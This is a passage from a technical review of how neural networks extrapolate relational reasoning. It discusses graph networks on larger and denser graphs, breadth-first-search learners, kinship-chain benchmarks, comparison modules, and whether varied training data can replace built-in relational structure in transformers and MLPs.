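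Yehudai and colleagues describe each node by its local pattern, which in the simplest case is its number of neighbours. A more detailed pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those has, and so on. They prove that a graph network can assign any output to each pattern, much as a lookup table does. If every large graph contains a pattern missing from the small ones, some weights solve the task perfectly on small graphs but give arbitrarily large errors on large ones.

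Training often finds weights that work on small graphs but not on larger ones. In one experiment, researchers labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed graph network, so a solution that worked at every size existed. They trained a second network on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, where any two nodes had a 30% chance of being connected. When they kept the chance at 30%, the network's error rose steadily as the graphs grew to 150 nodes, because each node had more neighbours. When they lowered the chance to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the network generalised much better.

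They then used seven real datasets of molecules and social networks, training on the smaller half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on new small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 15 points on five datasets and did not fall on the other two. Pre-training the network to describe local patterns, including those in unlabelled large graphs, raised the average on large graphs to 67.5%. Using a few labelled large graphs also helped.

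### Perfect training and early mistakes

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out whole algorithms step by step. The standard benchmark, CLRS, has 30 textbook algorithms. *FloydNet* (2026) uses a typical setup, training on problems of size 16 and testing on problems of size 64, and extends the tests to size 256.

Some designs have solved parts of this problem. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that discrete neural algorithmic reasoning, which restricts each node to a fixed set of states and processes numbers separately, reached perfect scores on several graph algorithms outside the training distribution. The problem remains across the benchmark as a whole, and *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) calls generalisation to unseen sizes a critical challenge.

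*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, October 2026) shows how hard it can be to detect a failure when a graph network learns breadth-first search. This algorithm starts at one node and in each round marks all the neighbours of the nodes it has already reached. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a graph network on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes, correcting it after every round, and repeated the training 23 times from different starting weights.

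All 23 networks were perfect on sparse mazes up to 403 steps deep. Six failed on graphs that were both deep and dense, although they had reproduced every step of every training graph without error. They worked correctly for a while and then marked nodes the search had not yet reached, sometimes the entire graph at once.

The cause was each node's number of neighbours, which the network received as an input although the algorithm does not need it. In dense graphs, this number was at the edge of the training range or beyond it, and over many rounds it pushed the network's internal state towards values that triggered false marks. The training graphs were too shallow to reveal this, since 99% of them were at most five steps deep.

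| Version of the network | Runs with no errors on deep, dense graphs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 23 |
| No input for the number of neighbours | 23 of 23 |
| No such input, and sums of neighbours' states instead of averages | 8 of 23 |

The last row fits Xu and colleagues' explanation. A sum over neighbours grows with the number of neighbours, while an average stays in roughly the same range even in a dense graph. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set also removed every failure of the original network.

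The benchmark's own models don't use the number of neighbours as an input, but some of them began to make false marks after a fixed number of rounds, on both sparse and dense graphs. One began at round 18 on the benchmark's deepest test graphs, which have 1,600 nodes.

### Chains of family relations

In a kinship puzzle, the solver combines relations instead of distances. If Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. If Carl is Dana's brother, Ann is normally Dana's grandmother too. A solver can work through a chain of any length by repeatedly replacing two relations with one.

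*CLUTRR* (2019) turned this into a benchmark of short stories, each about people who appear in no other example. The main difficulty is the length of the chain. In the version used by *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), the training stories have chains of two to four relations, and the test stories have two to ten.

Small errors add up over long chains. If a network combines two relations correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets about 94% of four-relation chains right, since each takes three combinations. Ten-relation chains take nine combinations, and accuracy falls to about 83%.

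*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a module that learned all 62 of the benchmark's rules exactly in each of six runs. Given each story as a graph of stated relations, it correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten relations. The best earlier system in the published comparison had scored 98% on chains of ten. The module's only errors were on nine shorter stories for which the benchmark's rules give two answers.

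Extracting the relations from the text is a separate difficulty. When an open language model with 7 billion parameters read the stories for the module, the combined system outperformed every other system without hand-written rules except frontier reasoning models. Those models did better on the full task, but they have trained on far more than short kinship stories. More reasoning does not always help smaller models. In *PBEBench* (2025), open reasoning models did only slightly better than other open models on these stories, and two of them did best at medium effort because longer reasoning more often ended without an answer.

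CLUTRR is also limited because a model can solve it by following a single path from person to person. Harder puzzles require combining several paths. For example, if one path shows that Ann is Bob's mother or aunt, and another shows that she is his aunt or grandmother, then she must be his aunt.

*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) tested language models on spatial problems of this kind and found that their disjunctive reasoning was shallow. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) introduced NoRA, a benchmark that includes ambiguous facts and puzzles that no single path can solve. The leading neural models designed for such reasoning struggled with it. A network built to follow paths has the wrong bias for these puzzles, however well it handles long chains. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of what those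 models can do.

### Comparing objects on a single scale

Larger values cause trouble even when there are only two objects to compare. The 2020 comparison module that improved results on matrix puzzles deals with this by reducing each object to very few numbers, often just one, before it compares them:

comparison of x and y = c( p(x) − p(y) )

Here p is a learned function that places each object on a scale, and c is a small network that interprets the difference. The module can run several of these comparisons in parallel, one for each relevant attribute.

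Taking differences helps because they can match differences seen in training even when the values are new. For example, 130 and 120 differ by 10, as do 30 and 20. If p is linear, c receives the same input for both pairs.

One test was to find the largest number in a set. The networks trained on sets of 2 to 20 numbers between 0 and 100. The test sets had up to 40 numbers, all between 100 and 200.

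| Network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Deep Sets, taking an average | 73.22 |
| Set Transformer, which uses attention | 1.62 |
| Deep Sets, taking a maximum | 0.51 |
| Set Transformer with the comparison module | 0.0015 |

Building in a maximum removed most of the error in Deep Sets, as it would in a graph network. The module did even better without a built-in maximum. The test values lie outside the training range, but both ranges are 100 wide, so the differences between test values stay within the range of differences in training.

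The module also outperformed an MLP on attributes other than size, which was tested in the experiment described earlier. For values beyond the training range, it scored 97.7% on brightness, against the MLP's 78.5%, and 79.1% on horizontal position, against 66.1%.

One number per object worked better than two. With two, the module placed the training objects close to a line, which is enough to represent one attribute. Objects with larger values fell away from that line, in regions where c had not been trained, and its answers there were unreliable.

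### When graph structure extrapolates

A graph network generalises to larger problems when each learned part either receives inputs similar to those in training or has to compute a function it can extrapolate correctly, which for a ReLU network usually means a linear function. The architecture must provide any other operations, such as taking the minimum in a shortest-path calculation. Sharing a function across all edges is not enough, because larger graphs can change the inputs to that function. A graph network that doesn't meet these conditions may only fit the graph sizes and neighbourhoods in its training data.

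Low training error is not enough to distinguish these cases, as the breadth-first search networks show. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend testing on deep graphs and checking the range of every input and every combined message on the larger problems. The range check would have caught the failures caused by dense neighbourhoods, but false marks that begin after a fixed number of rounds appear only on deep graphs.

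Choosing the right operation is harder when nobody knows the algorithm. A designer whose network must compute shortest paths knows to take a minimum. For a property of a molecule or a social network, there may be no known procedure to copy, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right operation then takes expert knowledge or an extensive search. In such cases, adding some larger graphs to the training data may be more practical.

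## Whether built-in structure is still needed when training data are varied

More varied training data may substitute for built-in structure when designers do not know which structure to build in. Li and Webb tested this on ABA and ABB patterns by changing the data and the architecture separately. The results favour data, since even a plain MLP learned the patterns. This seems to contradict an earlier proof in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) that an MLP cannot learn such a pattern for symbols absent from training, however much data it receives.

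### Changing a role inside the network

In Li and Webb's text version of the task, "cat dog cat plane car" continues with "plane", and "cat dog dog plane car" continues with "car". The four different tokens are chosen at random from the vocabulary, so the rule can't be inferred from which tokens appear. The standard network was a transformer trained from scratch, with the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

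A right answer does not show whether the network represents the rule separately from the tokens. Li and Webb therefore altered the network's internal activity and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They recorded the activity at the third token, where the two patterns first differ, for 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activity at that position in every layer:

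new activity = old activity + (average for ABB − average for ABA)

The tokens stay the same. If the network represents "the third item repeats the first" independently of the tokens, the alteration should change that representation to "the third item repeats the second" and the answer from "plane" to "car". The flip rate is the share of about 400 test prompts for which the altered network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

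The transformer developed three symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two kinds of head. Instead, it kept the two tokens of the unfinished row in separate parts of its internal vector and rotated whichever token the rule required into the part that determines the output. Training on this small task therefore reproduced Llama3-70B's method of inferring the rule but led to a different method of applying it.

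### What more varied data changed

| What varied | Least varied | Flip rate | Most varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts (vocabulary of 10,000) | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

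The first row is weak evidence of how the network represents the rule, because networks trained on 200 prompts fitted those prompts and failed on new ones. The last row is more informative, because those networks answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly however many tokens had a fixed role, yet the flip rate fell as that share rose. Many of them had evidently learned which tokens go with which role. With a vocabulary of 100 and every role fixed, they failed when the roles were swapped at test time, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed that test at every level of bias.

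The ten rules are patterns of five items, such as ABABA and ABCBA, while the two rules are patterns of three, so the difference in length may explain part of the rise.

Training time and network size also matter. Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply after much longer training. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as the network had needed to become accurate. A far smaller transformer, with two layers and half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate but already had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the large one learned first. If so, its limited capacity acted as an inductive bias that came from the design rather than the data.

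### A plain MLP and five million prompts

For the tests of architecture, Li and Webb used a vocabulary of 10,000 and five million training prompts. They removed one feature of the transformer at a time:

- With separate MLP weights for each position, the flip rate was still 100%.
- With one learned map in place of separate maps for queries, keys and values, it was also 100%.
- With a small MLP in place of the inner product, it was about 90% and varied more between runs.

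They then trained an MLP without attention, which received the embeddings of all the tokens joined end to end. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. At 24 prompts a step, that is roughly 960,000 prompts for the MLP and 480,000 for the transformer.

A second task gave similar results. The network receives a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". An equivalent intervention changed the answer every time in both the transformer and a deeper MLP. When every token had a fixed role in training, the intervention changed the answer only 44% of the time.

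These results show that neither attention nor inner products are necessary when data are this plentiful. Li and Webb gave every design the same five million prompts and did not include a bottleneck model, so the results don't establish whether architecture matters with less data. The evidence from the MLP is less specific because an MLP has no separate activity for each token, so the researchers had to alter its whole hidden state. They leave open how the MLP represents the rule.

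### What the theorems prove about new symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders, such as αβα, and each training example replaces the placeholders with symbols. The test uses symbols that don't appear in any training example. Same/different, match-to-sample and distribution-of-three are all template tasks.

Their result on MLPs turns Marcus's argument about untrained input units into a proof for whole networks. Suppose the network has a separate input unit for each symbol in each position, and R and S never occur in training. The second-position units for R and S then stay at zero throughout training, and their outgoing weights keep their random starting values. Swapping these two units turns the input R,R into R,S but doesn't change the probability of any training outcome. Averaged over random starting weights, the network's output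 must therefore be the same for R,R and R,S. If the correct outputs are 1 and −1, the average squared error is at least 1 on at least one of the pairs, which is no better than always answering 0.

This holds for any amount of training data and for both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Weights that solve the problem exist, but training does not reliably find them.

For transformers, the researchers proved the opposite, as long as the answer is a number, such as 1 for ABA and −1 for ABB. With high probability, the error on new symbols is at most about

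C/√n + C/√ρ

Here n is the number of training examples and C depends on the task. ρ measures data diversity and equals one divided by the highest chance that any particular symbol appears in an example of a given pattern. With 100 equally common symbols, each appears in one in every 50 "different" pairs, so ρ is 50. Adding examples made from the same few symbols reduces only the first term, so the guarantee requires many symbols as well as many examples.

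The proof concerns a very wide transformer with one attention layer, in which only the final weights change during training. It works because attention scores depend on the relation matrix, which records which positions hold the same symbol and is identical for A,A and R,R. An MLP with separate input units has no such signal at the start of training. It treats two inputs as similar only if they have the same symbol in the same position, so R,R is no more similar to A,A than to A,B.

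### One extra number for each attention head

The proof suggested a small change to the transformer. An ordinary head scores two embeddings x and y as xᵀMy, where M combines the learned query and key matrices. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add a multiple of the plain inner product:

score = xᵀMy + a (x · y)

The number a is the only new parameter in each head. If training makes it large, the head compares new symbols the same way as familiar ones. On several template tasks, adding it reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. Kerg and colleagues had found that learned asymmetric comparisons generalise worse than the plain inner product. This change adds the plain inner product to the learned comparison and still gives the network the objects' features.

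Tasks that require the network to name a new symbol are harder, even when it only has to copy the symbol. After training on A → A and B → B, the network should answer D when given D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, early in training, a transformer made only of attention layers makes almost no progress on D if its embeddings have very many dimensions. Training changes the weights mainly in the directions of familiar embeddings, and D's embedding is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Adding a second number to each head, which passes on a multiple of the item's own vector, removes this obstacle.

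The two additions also helped slightly with ordinary text. With 288 parameters added to GPT-2's 117 million, perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles fell from 16.83 to 16.40.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Li and Webb's main tests contained no new symbols, because the training and test prompts came from the same vocabulary. With five million prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token appeared about 2,000 times in training. Even when a test reversed the roles, so that a token that had always been A became B, training had already updated that token's embedding and the network had often had to give it as an answer. The theorem on MLPs concerns symbols that never appear in training, so it does not apply to these tests.

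The smallest training sets are an exception. With four different tokens in each prompt, 200 prompts cover at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens, so fewer than one test prompt in 20,000 would contain only familiar tokens. Even 5,000 prompts leave about 14% of the vocabulary unused. Part of the rise from near 0% to 100% may therefore come from covering more of the vocabulary rather than from seeing more combinations.

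The networks also differ, since Li and Webb's MLP looks up each token in one embedding table shared by all positions, whereas the theorem assumes separate input units for each position. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, show that the proof fails with a shared table. Swapping R and S in the table changes both positions at once, so R,S becomes S,R, which is still a "different" pair.

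They then trained an MLP of this kind on the same/different task, using half the symbols for training and the other half for testing. It did substantially better than chance once there were more than about 512 symbols in total, and was nearly perfect beyond about 4,096. An MLP with a shared embedding table can therefore learn "same" for symbols it has never encountered, if the training symbols are varied enough. But the table is itself built-in structure, since it applies one function to every object wherever it appears.

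None of this shows that Li and Webb's MLP would complete a row of held-out tokens. To do so, the MLP would have to output a token that had never been a correct answer in training, while Tong and Pehlevan's network only had to output "same" or "different".

### Five symbols instead of two thousand

The amount of variety an MLP needs in its training data also depends on how it trains. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied richness, or how much training changes a network's internal features. In lazy training, the opposite case, those features stay close to their random starting values and the network mostly learns how to combine them. A scaling factor on the network's output, with a matching learning rate, controls whether training is rich or lazy.

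With rich training, the hidden units of a two-layer MLP came to resemble this solution for "same":

output = |w · (x + y)| − k |w · (x − y)|

A positive output means "same". When x and y are equal, the second term is zero for any symbol, so the answer is right for new symbols too. When they differ, a large k usually makes the output negative. With a single w and k = 10, the output is negative for about 94% of random pairs that differ. Weyde and Kopparti had to add fixed units that computed differences, but here training produced similar units by itself.

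The theory predicts an accuracy of about 97.5% on new symbols after training on only five, and simulations agreed closely. With lazy training, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of the embedding's length. Whether a network generalises therefore depends on more than its architecture and the diversity of its data.

The symbols in this theory are random vectors scattered evenly around zero, which makes the task easier than comparing drawings with a shared background. In tests with images, richer training still usually reduced the number of different objects needed. However, the richest network did worst at judging whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, possibly because it overfitted. The theory also covers only the relation "same", not rules such as ABA that combine several comparisons.

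### How much data each design needed

The table compares successful training runs. All the networks reached high accuracy, but the tasks and tests differ.

| Network and task | Objects in training | Training data | Held-out objects in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN, match-to-sample | 5 | 480 problems | Yes |
| ESBN, identity rules | 5 | 8,640 problems | Yes |
| MLP, same/different (2024) | About 2,000 | 1.28 million examples, including repeats | Yes |
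| Transformer, ABA and ABB | 10,000 | 100,000 different prompts | No |
| MLP, ABA and ABB | 10,000 | About 960,000 prompts before accuracy peaked | No |

On the two most similar tasks, the transformer was trained on about 12 times as many different problems as the ESBN and 2,000 times as many objects, and its test was easier. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the bottleneck helps. Webb and colleagues gave the ESBN a list of choices and used context normalisation, while Li and Webb's networks had to pick one token out of 10,000. Li and Webb also did not look for the smallest data set on which the MLP succeeds.

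The tenfold reduction in training data from the extra number in each attention head is better evidence, because it comes from otherwise identical transformers on the same tasks. It suggests that a suitable bias can greatly reduce the data a network needs, and that a network without the bias can do as well if it has enough data. Webb and colleagues make a similar point about older networks with memories. In a 2019 study, two such networks generalised to new objects after training on a dense sample of the possible objects, but one of them, the Neural Turing Machine, did poorly when trained on five characters.

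A relational bias reduces the data a network needs only if it suits the task. In 2024, Tong and Pehlevan compared a plain MLP, a transformer and a "bottleneck" MLP that received only the inner products between points. One task was to find which of five points on a circle was closest to a sixth. The bottleneck MLP learned this with the least computation, followed by the plain MLP and then the transformer. In another task, the networks had to find the one point of six that did not lie on a line with the others. The plain MLP succeeded, but the simplest bottleneck MLP failed because no single inner product identifies that point. With two more layers, the bottleneck MLP learned the task too. All the networks were trained on unlimited new examples, and Tong and Pehlevan accept that stronger biases might do better when data are limited.

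### Pretraining as a source of relational bias

A network can also acquire a bias from an earlier task. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied this with transitive inference (concluding from A > B and B > C that A > C). They put seven images in order, trained small transformers only on neighbouring pairs, and tested them on pairs further apart. The training pairs do not determine the answers for the more distant pairs, so the results show which solution a network tends to learn.

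When the order of the images stayed fixed throughout training, the network could store it in its weights, and it inferred comparisons it had not been shown. Like people and animals, it was most accurate on images far apart in the order. In a second version, every sequence had a new order and listed all its neighbouring pairs before the question. A network of the same design learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. It showed no transitive inference, apart from recognising the images at the two ends.

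Geerts and colleagues then trained a new copy on a different problem, linear regression. Each sequence gave examples of a linear function, and the network had to predict the next value. This network made transitive inferences about orders that appeared only in its input, even though it had not been trained on ordered images. Their explanation is that linear regression encourages a network to give each item a single number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

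The architecture was the same each time, so the preference for a consistent order came from the earlier task. But the earlier task had to suit the relation, just as a built-in comparison does. A network that had practised looking up pairs continued to do so. Geerts and colleagues tested new orders and new pairings, but did not reserve any unseen images for testing.

Large language models may have acquired a similar bias from their training text. Geerts and colleagues asked seven of them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle, where an order can wrap around. Six did better with the number line. The difference was largest when the stated order contradicted common knowledge, for example by making a goldfish larger than a whale, so the models could not rely on stored facts.

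Pretraining may produce the comparison that designers build into bottleneck models. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell ABA from ABB better than one with random starting weights. In some of the pretrained model's attention heads, the combined query and key matrix had unusually large values along its diagonal, which gives the attention score a component close to a plain inner product. They suggest that these heads explain the advantage, but comparing the two models does not rule out other effects of pretraining.

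### The same models on one grid

To find out how far data can replace structure, researchers would need to train six networks on the same ABA and ABB prompts: CoRelNet, an Abstractor, a standard transformer, a transformer with the two extra numbers in each head, an MLP with a shared embedding table, and a pretrained transformer. All six should use the same normalisation, and their settings, including richness, should be tuned equally carefully.

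The grid would cross vocabularies of 10, 50, 500 and 10,000 tokens with training sets of 200 to two million different prompts. Some combinations are impossible, since ten tokens can form only 10,080 different prompts. Each trained network would be tested separately on familiar tokens in their usual roles, familiar tokens in reversed roles, and held-out tokens.

CoRelNet cannot output a token because its final stage receives only similarity scores, so every network's output should instead indicate whether the first or second token of the unfinished row comes next. A separate test could require the general networks to output the token itself, which would show how many of their errors come from failing to copy the token and how many from missing the rule.

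If the general networks matched CoRelNet and the Abstractor on held-out tokens once the vocabulary was large enough, varied data could replace the built-in structure, and the grid would show how much data that takes. If a gap remained even with 10,000 tokens and two million prompts, the structure would still be improving generalisation beyond what that much data could achieve alone.
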